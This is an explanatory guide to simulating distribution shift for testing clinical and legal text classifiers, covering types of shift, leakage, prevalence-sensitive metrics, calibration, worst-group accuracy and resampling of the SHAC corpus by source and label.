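# Simulating distribution shift to test text classifiers in medicine and law

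## Distribution shift in clinical and legal text, and why it is simulated

A text classifier is a model that assigns a document to one or more of a fixed set of categories. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later applied to, and it can cause errors when the model relies on patterns that were useful in training. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to flag drug abuse in notes pooled from two hospitals. One hospital picked its notes from patients whom staff already suspected of using drugs, so most of the positive notes come from there. Its doctors also habitually use an abbreviation unrelated to drugs, and the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of drug abuse. When the hospital later sends notes from all its patients, the classifier flags many people who have never used drugs. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues,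 2026) presents a software library to test for this kind of failure.

### What the classifiers do

In hospitals, classifiers flag notes that mention drug use or suicidal thoughts, so that staff can follow up or researchers can count cases. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models decide from the social history section of a note whether a patient uses drugs now, used them in the past, or neither. In law, Ovcharov's *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) covers models trained to predict from the facts of a Ukrainian civil or commercial case whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) worked on classifying British legislation by topic, such as healthcare or finance, and on the harder task of identifying which articles of the European Convention on Human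 Rights a court found violated.

Ovcharov's models are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder converts a passage into numbers and uses the words on both sides of each word to represent it, as *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Fine-tuning then adjusts the encoder to predict the labels of documents whose labels are already known.

Most large language models instead learn to predict the next word from the words before it. A user can write instructions, paste in a note and ask for a label, with or without a few worked examples. Sakib and colleagues tried both, and they also fine-tuned a smaller language model on labelled notes, so the two families overlap. A prompted model's training data is harder to identify, because its associations come from a huge body of earlier text that the user usually cannot inspect, and from any examples in the prompt.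 Three examples from a single hospital are in effect a very small training set that reflects that hospital's habits.

### Four kinds of shift

Write $X$ for the text of a document, $Y$ for its label and $Z$ for its source, such as a hospital, ward, court or platform. The joint distribution $P(X,Y,Z)$ gives the probability of drawing any particular combination of the three. It breaks into steps:

$$P(X,Y,Z) = P(Z)\,P(Y \mid Z)\,P(X \mid Y,Z)$$

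The joint distribution of source, label and text can be written as P(source) × P(label | source) × P(text | source, label), where the vertical bar means "given". This corresponds to picking a source, then a label at the rate usual for that source, then a text from that source's documents with that label. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between training and later use, and the kinds of shift differ in which of the three factors changes.

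| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | virtual concept drift |
| Label | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | prior probability shift, target shift |
| Concept | $P(Y \mid X)$ | nothing in particular | real concept drift |
| Confounding | $P(Y \mid Z)$ | $Z$ still influences both $X$ and $Y$ | provenance shift, when $Z$ is a source |

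Under covariate shift, the documents change but the correct label for a given document stays the same. *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) gives the example of a smoking ban, after which fewer patients smoke but smoking leads to lung cancer as before. In law, transport legislation might begin to mention drones, but an archivist would still file it under transport. The shift causes difficulty because the classifier was trained on few documents of the new kind.

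Label shift is a change in the share of documents carrying each label. In Ding's example, flu patients cough and run fevers in both January and July, but there are far fewer of them in July. Suppose that 80% of notes on flu patients mention both symptoms, against 10% of other notes. If 20% of all patients have flu, two in three notes with both symptoms belong to flu patients. If 2% have it, only about one in seven do, so a classifier trained in winter will overestimate the probability of flu in summer. A legal counterpart is the surge in military criminal cases that Ovcharov describes in Ukraine after the full-scale invasion of 2022. A classifier that sorts judgments by offence would suddenly receive far more in one category.

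In the flu example, $P(Y \mid X)$ changed even though doctors' definition of flu did not. Definitions of label shift in the field differ on whether this can happen. Ding follows the common convention and holds $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed, while Tan and colleagues list $P(Y \mid X)$ as the fixed part. The two conditions agree only where the text determines the label with certainty, which ambiguous notes do not, so a tester who reads "label shift" in a paper should check which condition the paper uses.

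Concept shift is a change in the right label for the same document. For example, an insurer may revise its coding rules so that the same discharge note gets a different code this year than it did last year, or a court may overrule its own precedent so that facts it previously found lawful now count as a violation. More old data will not help, because the old labels are wrong for the new period. The name can also be confusing, because Ovcharov uses "temporal concept drift" more broadly, for any decline that follows when test data diverge from training data over time, whichever part of the distribution changed.

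The hospital abbreviation is a case of confounding shift. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, set two conditions for it: a variable $Z$ must influence both the wording and the label, and the rate of the label given $Z$ must change between training and use. $Z$ can also be a trait of the writer, such as sex in their example of a classifier that predicts from tweets whether someone smokes.

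Ding supplies invented figures for two hospitals. In training, 20 of Hospital A's 200 notes are positive, and 300 of Hospital B's 600. In the test set the rates swap, with 60 of 120 positive at A and 8 of 80 at B. The overall share of positives moves only from 40% to 34%, so anyone who checked $P(Y)$ alone would find little amiss. Now take some feature $w$ of the text that reveals the hospital and otherwise has no bearing on the label. Tan and colleagues show that a prediction from such a feature splits into two factors, which for a handful of sources gives:

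$$P(Y \mid w) = \sum_{z} P(Y \mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid w)$$

If only Hospital B uses the abbreviation, the second factor is 1 for B and 0 for A. Given the abbreviation alone, the probability that a note is positive is then 0.5 in training and 0.1 after the swap. The abbreviation still identifies the hospital just as well, but the rate of drug abuse among that hospital's notes has fallen.

In law, the source might be a court. Suppose the judges of one commercial court share a stock phrase and dismiss most of the claims they hear. If a reform then sends stronger claims to that court, a classifier trained on the earlier judgments will still treat the phrase as a sign of dismissal.

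If a hospital sends more notes than before and nothing else changes, $P(Z)$ changes but $P(Y \mid Z)$ stays the same. Tan and colleagues classify this separately, as subpopulation shift.

### What changes in hospitals

Clinical notes vary between institutions as well as over time. The systematic review *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning* reports that their structure and style may vary greatly from one institution to another. Section headings differ, and the local dialect may too. Another review, *From admission to discharge*, lists software, the time available to the writer and financial incentives as further sources of variation. A new note template can therefore change thousands of documents overnight even though the patients are the same. Guidelines and workflows also change, usually more slowly.

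Many clinical labels began as billing codes. *Artificial Intelligence Learning Semantics via External Resources for Classifying Diagnosis Codes* uses 103,390 discharge notes from a hospital in Taipei. Staff had coded them under ICD-10-CM, a standard catalogue of diagnoses, to claim insurance fees, and the insurer imposes a 10- to 20-fold fine for a wrong code. Such labels reflect what the insurer will accept as well as what was wrong with the patient. They can also miss many diagnoses. According to *From admission to discharge*, fewer than 29% of patients whom clinicians identify as having acute kidney injury receive the matching code. If a hospital began to code that condition diligently, the share of positives would rise, and many notes would be labelled differently even though their text was the same.

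Referral rules and case mix determine which patients appear in the notes. Tan and colleagues describe a classifier that looks for discussions of a patient's goals of care near the end of life. Its training notes come partly from palliative care specialists, who often have these discussions. If the palliative care service starts screening patients at random, the discussions become less common in its notes, and the classifier overestimates their rate. If another site opens a wing for intensive care planning, they become more common there, and the classifier underestimates it. Something similar can happen within a single hospital when the sickest patients go to particular doctors, whose writing style then becomes a marker of poor outcomes.

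Some changes fit more than one row of the table. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in what information staff record and when they record it. The patients and their illnesses stay the same. But if a clinic starts asking everyone about drugs, a note that omits the subject no longer suggests that nobody asked. Both the recorded text and what it implies about the patient have changed, so this is covariate shift and concept shift at once.

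### What changes in courts and statutes

Statutes are often amended or repealed. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of 1,670 legal questions built on Thai court decisions from 1949 to 2026, groups its questions by the most heavily altered statute each one cites. That statute had been amended in 759 questions and repealed in 424. The other 487 cite only text that was still in force and unchanged on 1 September 2026. These counts measure exposure to change, not the rate of concept shift, because a single altered citation moves a question out of the unchanged group, and an amendment may not affect the outcome of a case.

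Judges also change the law. Santosh and colleagues distinguish gradual drift, as social attitudes to privacy or discrimination change, from abrupt breaks, such as a landmark ruling or an overruled precedent. They cite the recognition of environmental rights within the right to life. Earlier work by Chalkidis and Søgaard attributed drift in legal topic tagging mainly to changes in the share of each label. Santosh and colleagues disagree, arguing that vocabulary also changes, even among documents with the same label. If they are right, $P(X \mid Y)$ changes over time, and a test that varies only the label shares will miss part of the drift.

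Upheaval outside the courts can change many aspects of legal text at once. Ukraine lost courts in occupied territory from 2014, reformed its judiciary in 2017 and came under martial law in 2022, which changed procedural deadlines and introduced new offences such as collaboration. Ovcharov uses these events to divide the country's decisions into three periods. However, the decisions come from civil and commercial courts, where new criminal offences should seldom be the matter in dispute, so not every change will have affected the classifier directly.

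### Why testers construct the shift

In medicine, privacy usually prevents the obvious test, which is to collect documents from the new hospital or period and run the classifier on them. *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning* found that most of the studies it covered used only notes from the authors' own institutions, and that other researchers could rarely get access to those notes. Only nine studies used data from two institutions. Tan and colleagues faced the same shortage and added public datasets to their library, with sex, race or genre standing in for the source. Privacy is a weaker reason to simulate in law because courts are often more open with their documents. Ukraine's public register, for example, holds over 100 million.

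Labels are a second obstacle, because someone qualified has to read each document. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* describes a classifier for which two physicians labelled notes according to whether the patient was actively bleeding. Labelling is expensive, so training sets stay small, and Landeiro and Culotta point out that in a small set a label can be associated with a source by chance alone. Future court judgments can't be labelled because they haven't been written yet. Ding adds that the most extreme shifts may never appear in the available data, though events like COVID-19 show that they occur.

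Even when real documents from before and after a shift exist, they seldom show which change lowered a classifier's score. Ukrainian legal procedure, courts and caseloads all changed between 2013 and 2022, for example, so a drop in score can't be attributed to any one of them. A simulated shift can vary one factor while holding the others fixed, and it can also provide a known correct answer. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) used real intensive care records (vital signs and demographics rather than text) but simulated the outcomes and the process that determines which outcomes are observed. The researchers could then compare each estimate of a model's error with the true error. They kept the real differences between hospitals because they considered real covariate shifts more complex and harder to handle than simulated ones.

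Testers can produce shifted data from the documents they already have in four ways. They can resample, drawing documents in chosen proportions so that, for instance, positive notes come mostly from a different hospital than in training. They can split the collection by source or date. *Drift Happens* (2026) splits by date, training a model on everything up to one period and testing it on the other periods. They can also rewrite documents. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) catalogues changes such as misspellings and paraphrases, and testers can also make changes such as removing every mention of alcohol from a social history. Finally, they can relabel documents, keeping the text the same but changing which answers count as correct, as a new coding rule or statute would.

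## Planning a shift test and measuring the loss

A shift test should begin with a written prediction of what will change. For the palliative care service in the earlier example, the tester might predict that, from next year, random screening will make goals-of-care discussions rarer in the service's notes. This is a change in $P(Y \mid Z)$ for one source, so the tester resamples the notes to match. The tester would instead rewrite notes to simulate a new template, or relabel them to simulate a revised coding rule. Without a written prediction, the tester may run whatever shift is easiest to create from the data, such as a split by date, and get a lower score that nobody can connect to a change the hospital expects.

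The method should change that one distribution and hold the rest fixed. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the training set and every test set are half positive and draw half their documents from each of two sources, so only the relationship between label and source changes.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) shows how a second change can increase the measured loss. The researchers trained models to answer questions about encyclopedia articles in one subject, such as history, and tested them on another, such as science. Some questions had no answer in the article. When every subject had the same share of these questions (20%), RoBERTa-large's largest loss was 6.0 points. When the share varied from 5% to 40% across subjects, the largest loss was 13.7 points, though the average loss stayed below half a point. Anyone who saw only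 the second result would attribute the largest loss to the subject matter, although it came largely from the mix of questions. Comparing label shares, source shares and document lengths across the test sets in a table before running any model will usually reveal this kind of problem.

### Keeping patients and cases together

All documents from one patient or one legal case belong on the same side of the split. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates why with an imaginary program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. The program gets about half of people right when tested on people it has never seen. If each person has ten recordings and the tester holds out one recording at a time, the program can match it to the same person's other nine, because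 only the slow healthy person walks at 0.4. Accuracy is then 100%, but the program has learned to recognise people and can't recognise the disease. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* calls the first kind of test subject-wise and the second record-wise.

Which records to keep together when splitting the data depends on what will be new when the classifier is used. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, note that a claim about new hospitals requires keeping whole hospitals out of the training data. They also warn that repeating a bad split many times only makes the wrong answer look stable.

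Copies of the same text are a worse problem than repeated authors. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, examined 262,276 Reddit posts, including 113,081 artificial variants made by swapping synonyms and deleting words. After a random split, 29.1% of the test posts were near-duplicates of training posts. When the researchers traced each variant to its probable original, they found that 50.2% of the test posts came from the same original as a training post. The same was true of 30.0% of the test posts that passed the duplicate filter. To prevent this, the researchers split the original posts first, kept variants only of the training posts, and tested on originals alone.

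Leakage between training and test data inflates scores by widely varying amounts. Boulila and colleagues cite work by Hammad and Rababah in which macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 once the data was split before posts were cut up and duplicated. *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* describes the same fault, in which long posts are cut into chunks before the split and pieces of one post land in both the training and test sets. But in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), letting the same authors appear in both sets raised F1 by only about 0.7 points. Most of the difference is probably because chunks and variants of a post share much of their text, whereas different posts by one author share a style.

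Leakage can make the loss in a shift test look larger or smaller than it is. If the in-distribution test set shares patients with the training set and the shifted set comes from another hospital, only the in-distribution score is inflated, so the loss looks too large. If both test sets contain training patients, the measured loss may disappear.

The answer can also leak through the text. As *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) explains, a final judgment contains the verdict, so a model given the whole judgment can find the outcome there. A classifier that does this may look robust across courts and years because the verdict is easy to find in all of them. A near-perfect score with almost no loss under shift should therefore raise suspicion of leakage.

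*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of the UK Employment Tribunal, limits valid inputs to material available before the decision. It cites research by Medvedeva and colleagues on the European Court of Human Rights, in which models performed worse when they used documents from before the judgment instead of summaries written afterwards. Part of such a drop may come from missing information, since early documents don't contain everything the court later considered.

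Clinical notes need similar care. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) splits notes by patient, masks terms that reveal an upcoming discharge, and builds the model's vocabulary from training notes only.

### Training size, seeds and model selection

Resampling to a chosen mix can limit the size of a training set. If hospital A has only 300 positive notes, a training set in which A supplies most of the positives has to be small. Unless the user sets the sizes, Tan and colleagues' toolkit keeps as many documents as the requested mix allows, so two training sets with different mixes can also differ in size. Calderon and colleagues found that more training documents raised scores on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and in classification tasks tended to shrink the worst losses. A tester who compares a model trained on 8,000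 notes with one trained on 2,000 may therefore mistake a shortage of data for a lack of robustness. One sign of a shortage is that the second model also does worse on its own in-distribution test set. Cutting every training set to the size of the smallest removes this difference.

Fine-tuning also involves random choices, such as the order of the training documents. A number called the seed determines these choices. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five seeds on each of several language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 4.3 points on one task and 0.3 on another (variances of 18.22 and 0.07). Tan and colleagues also used five seeds and found that, on shifted data, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy ranged from 1 to 9 points depending on the method and dataset. Models with similar in-distribution scores could differ widely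 on shifted data. With a single seed, a four-point advantage for one method may be luck and may reverse on a second run. The resampled documents are also drawn at random, so the tester should redraw them as well as retrain the model.

Training produces many candidate models, because the tester tries several settings and saves checkpoints (copies of the model partway through). The tester should choose among them without looking at the shifted test set. Choosing by the shifted score is called oracle selection, and Tan and colleagues reject it as a benchmark because nobody has that score before deployment. They tried 16 random settings for each method and dataset and chose by worst-group accuracy on documents set aside for validation.

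Scores on unfamiliar text can be erratic during training, which makes it tempting to pick the checkpoint that scored best on the shifted test documents. Calderon and colleagues found that average scores settled within a few passes through the training data, while the lowest score on an unfamiliar domain kept fluctuating. Picking that checkpoint would make the classifier look more robust than it is, and the apparent robustness would shrink on a fresh sample of shifted documents. If a hospital will have labelled notes from the new setting before launch, the tester can use some of them to choose a checkpoint, but must keep others untouched for the final score.

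### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues define two measures of loss from three scores. Let $SS$ be the score of a model trained and tested on the source data, $TT$ the score of a model trained and tested on the target (shifted) data, and $ST$ the score of the source model on the target data. Then:

$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

$$\text{source drop} = \text{target drop} + (SS - TT)$$

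The last term, $SS - TT$, measures how much the two kinds of data differ in difficulty when each model is tested on the kind it was trained on. It is part of the source drop even though it doesn't involve the transferred model. The table below uses the researchers' invented scores but replaces their text domains with hospitals.

| Trained at | Used at | $SS$ | $TT$ | $ST$ | Source drop | Target drop | Their name for the case |
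|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A | C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| C | A | 70 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 10 | Unobserved |
| B | A | 80 | 90 | 95 | −15 | −5 | No Challenge |

The classifier from A loses 15 points at both B and C. At B, it scores 5 points lower than a classifier trained on B's own notes would. C's notes are hard to classify, and the classifier from A still beats the local one there by 5 points. In the third row, the score rises after the move, so a hospital that measured only the drop from the source score would be satisfied, even though a local classifier would score 10 points higher.

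The researchers use mathematics problems to explain how a target drop can be negative. A model trained on elementary problems can solve the easy questions in a graduate-level set, while one trained only on the graduate set may not learn even the basics because the problems are too hard.

The study covered more than 14,000 shifts, 21 models and seven tasks, with text that included product reviews, encyclopedia articles and Reddit posts. For fine-tuned models, both drops were positive in over half the shifts in most tasks. The source drop varied more than the target drop in every task, and large source drops mostly occurred when the target data was harder. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop among fine-tuned models, but only 6% of the variation in the target drop. The source drop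 includes the difference in difficulty by definition, which explains part of this contrast. In two sentiment tasks, however, the difference in difficulty accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the source drop, so a large source drop can also mean that the model transfers badly. The researchers recommend reporting both measures, or the target drop if only one is possible.

Neither drop measures how well a model scores after the shift. On one of the sentiment tasks, GPT-4 with four worked examples in the prompt lost 3 points on average when the examples came from a different domain, while the best fine-tuned model lost 27. Their scores after the shift were almost equal, at 47.9 and 47.2. The fine-tuned model lost more because it had scored much higher on its own domain.

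Calderon and colleagues call the target drop a more theoretical measure, because a developer often has no training data from the new setting. This is less of a problem in a simulation, where the tester makes the shifted documents and can set some aside to train a second model, using as many documents as the first model had and no patients from the test set. Under confounding shift, however, a model trained on the reversed mix of labels and sources can learn the reversed shortcut, which raises $TT$ and therefore the target drop. A third model, trained on a balanced mix, gives a fairer reference.

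Sometimes there are enough new labels to test a model but too few to train one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this case, using the example of a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler split of the same kind of loss. Let $Z_0(x)$ be the model's average error on documents like $x$ in the old setting, and $Z_1(x)$ its average error on them in the new one. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the old and new documents, the rise in error is:

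$$\underbrace{E_1[Z_0]-E_0[Z_0]}_{\text{different documents}}+\underbrace{E_1[Z_1-Z_0]}_{\text{different outcomes for similar documents}}$$

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of short notes and 20% of long ones, and the share of long notes grows from a fifth to half. If nothing else changes, its overall error rate should rise from 8% to 12.5%. If the observed rate is instead 17.5% because the error rate on long notes has risen to 30%, then 4.5 percentage points of the increase come from the new mix of notes and 5 from a change in how long notes relate to their labels. This calculation works only if the old data contain documents similar to the new ones.

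### Scores that move with prevalence

Prevalence is the share of documents that are positive. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 finds 80% of the positive documents, and with a specificity of 0.90 it correctly passes over 90% of the negative ones. Here is the same classifier on 1,000 documents at two prevalences:

| | 40% positive | 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found | 320 | 80 |
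| Positives missed | 80 | 20 |
| False alarms | 60 | 90 |
| Negatives passed over | 540 | 810 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.89 |

F1 falls by 23 points and accuracy rises by 3, although the classifier treats each kind of document exactly as before. With prevalence $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the formula is:

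$$F_1=\frac{2\pi s}{\pi s+\pi+(1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

A tester can use it to recompute two F1 scores at a common prevalence before comparing them.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, sort common metrics by whether they change with prevalence. Precision, accuracy, F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient and Cohen's kappa do. Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy (the mean of those two) do not, and neither does ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive document scores above a random negative one. In one of their scenarios, ROC-AUC stayed at 0.866 when the share of positives fell from 50% to 1%, while average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. All this assumes that the kinds of documents within each class stay the same. If the new patients have milder symptoms, sensitivity can change too.

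The change matters to anyone who acts on the flags. At 40% prevalence, 16% of the flagged notes are false alarms, and at 10% more than half are, so a nurse who reads them will waste a much larger share of that reading time. A researcher who estimates cases by counting flags would get 380 instead of 400 at 40% prevalence, and 170 instead of 100 at 10%. The fall in F1 doesn't show whether the model has picked up a hospital's habits. Sensitivity and specificity, calculated separately for each source, are more useful for that. People deciding whether to deploy the model need to know its precision at the prevalence the hospital expects.

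Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), the target population had more positives than the source, and a new method seemed to beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1 on diabetes data. Both models called a case positive above a probability of 0.5. When the researchers tuned the baseline's threshold on source data, the advantage vanished. The data were health records in tables, but the same thing can happen with text. The researchers recommend tuning every model's threshold on source data and reporting scores that need no threshold, such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. However, the Brier score also changes with prevalence, as Baygin and colleagues note in their guide to metrics.

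### Calibration under shift

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed rates, so that about 70% of the documents it rates at 0.7 are positive. Ranking metrics such as ROC-AUC don't measure calibration. Baygin and colleagues made two altered versions of a set of 5,000 predictions, one less confident than the original and one more confident. All three sets had the same ROC-AUC (0.825) and accuracy (0.769). The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between predicted and observed rates over bands of probability, was 0.013 for the original and about 0.1 for the other two.

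Label shift makes a classifier poorly calibrated even when it still ranks cases correctly. In the flu example, the winter odds that a note with both symptoms belonged to a flu patient were 2:1. In summer, the odds of flu among all patients fall from 1:4 to 1:49, so the tester multiplies 2 by $(1/49)/(1/4)$ and gets odds of about 0.16, or a probability of about one in seven. This correction needs only the new prevalence, but it works only if $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed, and it does not correct for concept shift.

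Adjusting a classifier's probabilities on familiar data can even worsen its calibration on shifted data. Boulila and colleagues averaged three calibrated encoders and found the ensemble under-confident on their own data, where the best correction made its probabilities more extreme. On an outside collection from the same platform, the ensemble was over-confident, so the same correction would have made it more so. A shift test should therefore measure calibration separately on the shifted set.

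### Worst-group accuracy and small groups

Average accuracy can hide a group that the classifier handles badly. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 notes from two hospitals, hospital A has 450 negative notes and 50 positive ones, and hospital B has 50 negative and 450 positive. A classifier that relies on signs of which hospital a note came from gets 96% of each large group right and 50% of each small one. Its accuracy is 91%, but its worst-group accuracy is 50%. If the mix at each hospital then reverses, accuracy drops to 55% and worst-group accuracy is still 50%, so the weakness was measurable before the shift.

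Worst-group accuracy stays the same because resampling changes the size of each group, defined by label and source, but not the kind of note in it. If worst-group accuracy changes a lot in such a test, the tester should check how the software defines a group. In this example, accuracy grouped by hospital alone would fall from 91% to 55%.

The worst group is often a small one, which makes its score uncertain. If the classifier gets $k$ of $n$ documents right and $\hat p = k/n$, the 95% Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$, is:

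$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 40 correct out of 50, the centre is 0.779 and the half-width is 0.109, so the observed accuracy of 0.80 has an interval from 0.67 to 0.89. With 400 correct out of 500, the interval would run from 0.76 to 0.83. Differences are harder to estimate precisely. If the classifier gets 45 of 50 right before a shift and 40 of another 50 right afterwards, an approximate interval for the 10-point loss runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 24.

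Taking the lowest of several group scores biases the result downward. If the true accuracy were 80% in each of four groups of 50, the lowest observed score would average about 74%. A shifted test set with smaller groups than the in-distribution set can therefore show a lower worst-group accuracy by chance alone.

Macro-F1 has a related weakness because it gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. In the study by Boulila and colleagues, a class with 75 of the 22,380 test posts accounted for 71% of the improvement over the best single model.

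Fifty notes also contain less information than the formula assumes if they come from a few patients. In one scenario by Baygin and colleagues, 700 recorded segments came from 10 participants, and a classifier that was right about 7 of the 10 had an interval from 0.35 to 0.93. When patients have more than one note, the tester should resample whole patients with replacement and recompute the score each time to see how much it varies.

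## Resampling records to change how labels and sources go together

Suppose a tester expects positive notes to become rarer at one hospital and more common at another. The tester can often simulate this with existing notes by choosing which ones go into the training and test sets, without changing any text or labels. *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) describes a procedure for this. It starts from documents with a binary label and a binary attribute, such as the writer's sex. The tester picks a value $b$, the share of positives in one of the two groups, and uses a different $b$ for training and for testing. The tester then draws documents at random, without replacement, to match each $b$ while keeping the overall share of positives and the share of each group the same in both sets.

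In their 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta illustrate the resampling with 100 Twitter users, 25 for each combination of sex and city (New York or Los Angeles). They set the share of men who live in New York to 30% in the training set and 90% in the test set. Half of the users in each set must still be men and half must still live in New York, so the share of women who live there must be 70% in training and 10% in testing. With only 25 users in each group, the training set can hold about 71 users and the test set about 55. For the actual experiment, they started with 6,000 users, varied $b$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in both sets, and drew five pairs of sets for each combination of values.

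### The shift ratio

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, adapted the procedure to clinical notes from two institutions. They describe each set by the ratio of the two sources' positive rates:

$$\alpha = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, positives are equally common in both sources, so the source carries no information about the label. The training set has one value, $\alpha_{train}$, and the tester draws several test sets with different values of $\alpha_{test}$. The shift grows as $\alpha_{test}$ moves further from $\alpha_{train}$.

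A ratio doesn't determine two rates by itself, but it does once the overall share of positives and the share of each source are fixed. The overall share is a weighted average of the two rates:

$$P(Y=1) = P(Z=0)\,P(Y=1 \mid Z=0) + P(Z=1)\,P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)$$

By the definition of $\alpha$, the last rate equals $\alpha\,P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)$. Substituting this and solving gives:

$$P(Y=1 \mid Z=0) = \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Z=0) + \alpha\,P(Z=1)}$$

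The proportion of positive documents in one source is $\alpha$ times the proportion in the other. When half of all documents are positive and each source supplies half of them, the two proportions are $1/(1+\alpha)$ and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so Landeiro and Culotta's $b = 0.9$ corresponds to $\alpha = 9$.

Holding $P(Y)$ and $P(Z)$ fixed means that a lower score can't be due to rarer positives, which reduce precision, F1 and AUPRC, or to a larger share of records from a source that is harder to classify.

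The random draw also holds $P(X \mid Y,Z)$ fixed, since the positive notes drawn from a source are a random selection of that source's positive notes, however many are drawn. A real change may alter this distribution. If a hospital used to send notes only for patients whom staff suspected of using drugs and now sends everyone's, more of its positive notes may describe milder or less obvious use. Random resampling changes the number of positive notes but not the share of them that describe such use.

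### The notes in SHAC

The standard dataset for this test is the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC). *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2020) describes how it was built from the social history sections of notes at two institutions. Some are from discharge summaries written between 2001 and 2012 in MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The rest are from emergency, admission, progress and discharge notes written between 2008 and 2019 at the University of Washington (UW) and Harborview medical centres. The two sources therefore differ in hospital, period, kind of patient and kind of note, so a classifier has many ways to tell them apart.

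Four medical students marked whether each section described drug use as current, past or absent. Ding and colleagues count current and past use as positive and everything else as negative. They chose drug use over alcohol, tobacco, employment and housing because its rate differed most between the two sources: 41.1% in UW and 19.8% in MIMIC.

Ding and colleagues think that gap between the sources probably comes from sampling, and it does not mean that UW patients use drugs twice as often. Lybarger and colleagues used active learning to select 71% of the training notes, which is about half of the whole corpus. In active learning, a classifier is trained on the notes labelled so far and then used to pick new ones that differ from each other and for which its predictions are uncertain. Selecting notes this way raised the number that mention drug use, homelessness and unemployment.

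This does little harm to a test of shortcuts, since a classifier can exploit a difference in rates whatever caused it. But the scores are a poor guide to how well the classifier would do on ordinary notes. Label errors are a smaller concern. If they are more common in one source's positives, resampling changes the number of wrong labels in the test set along with $\alpha$. Lybarger and colleagues measured agreement between students on 300 MIMIC notes and found it very high for mentions of drugs (a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they report no such figure for the UW notes.

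### Drawing the sets

Ding and colleagues use 4,405 of the 4,480 sections that Lybarger and colleagues report. They pool the original training, development and test notes and draw new sets from the pool. Let $Z=0$ be UW and $Z=1$ be MIMIC. The training set has 2,000 notes. In this example, half come from each source, and the positive rates are 0.5 at UW and 0.2 in MIMIC, close to the real rates. This gives $\alpha_{train} = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and an overall share of positives of 0.35.

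In a test set of 500 notes at $\alpha = 2$, positives are twice as common in MIMIC as at UW. The formula gives a UW rate of $0.35/(0.5 + 2 \times 0.5) = 0.233$, and the MIMIC rate is double that, 0.467. With 250 notes from each source, the tester needs about 58 positive UW notes and 117 positive MIMIC notes.

| | UW positive | UW negative | MIMIC positive | MIMIC negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 1,040 | 1,488 | 371 | 1,506 |
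| Training set, α = 0.4 | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| Left for testing | 540 | 988 | 171 | 706 |
| Test set, α = 0.4 | 125 | 125 | 50 | 200 |
| Test set, α = 2 | 58 | 192 | 117 | 133 |

Drawing the training set leaves 171 positive MIMIC notes, which is enough for the test draw. Both test sets contain 175 positives and 250 notes from each source, so those totals alone would not reveal the shift.

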